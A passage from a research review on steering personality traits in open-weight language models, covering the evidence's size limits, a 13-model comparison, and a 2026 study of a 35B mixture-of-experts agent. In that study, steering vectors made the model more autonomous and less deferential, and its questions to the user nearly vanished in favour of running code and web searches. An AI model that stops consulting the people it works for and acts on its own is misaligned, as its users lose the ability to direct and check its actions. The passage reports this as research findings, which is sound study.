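Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering or retraining a model requires access to its internals, which outside researchers don't have for the strongest commercial systems. Evidence is also thinner for the larger open-weight models. Blas and colleagues compressed their models above 12 billion parameters to 4-bit precision, and *Persona Cartography* tested its 27- and 32-billion-parameter models without the full set of judge scores. The steering study of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 scored only the target trait.

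The 13-model comparison shows faint signs that model size matters. All five models above 8 billion parameters fit the prediction for agreeableness and conscientiousness, compared with five of the eight smaller models. For extraversion and openness, none of the five larger models fits the prediction, while four of the smaller ones do. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance. If size made no difference, the four fits for extraversion and openness would all be among the eight smaller models about one time in ten.

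The closest result to a cross-trait matrix above that range comes from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). It uses a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and tests five traits of AI agents, such as autonomy, persistence and tool use. All five steering vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. For example, the persistence vector raised persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29.

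The model's actions still differed between vectors. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Under the autonomy vector, these questions almost disappeared, and the model split most of its calls between running code and searching the web. Under the tool-use vector, 88% of its calls were web searches. The two edits would have looked much more alike than they were from the autonomy and deference scores alone.
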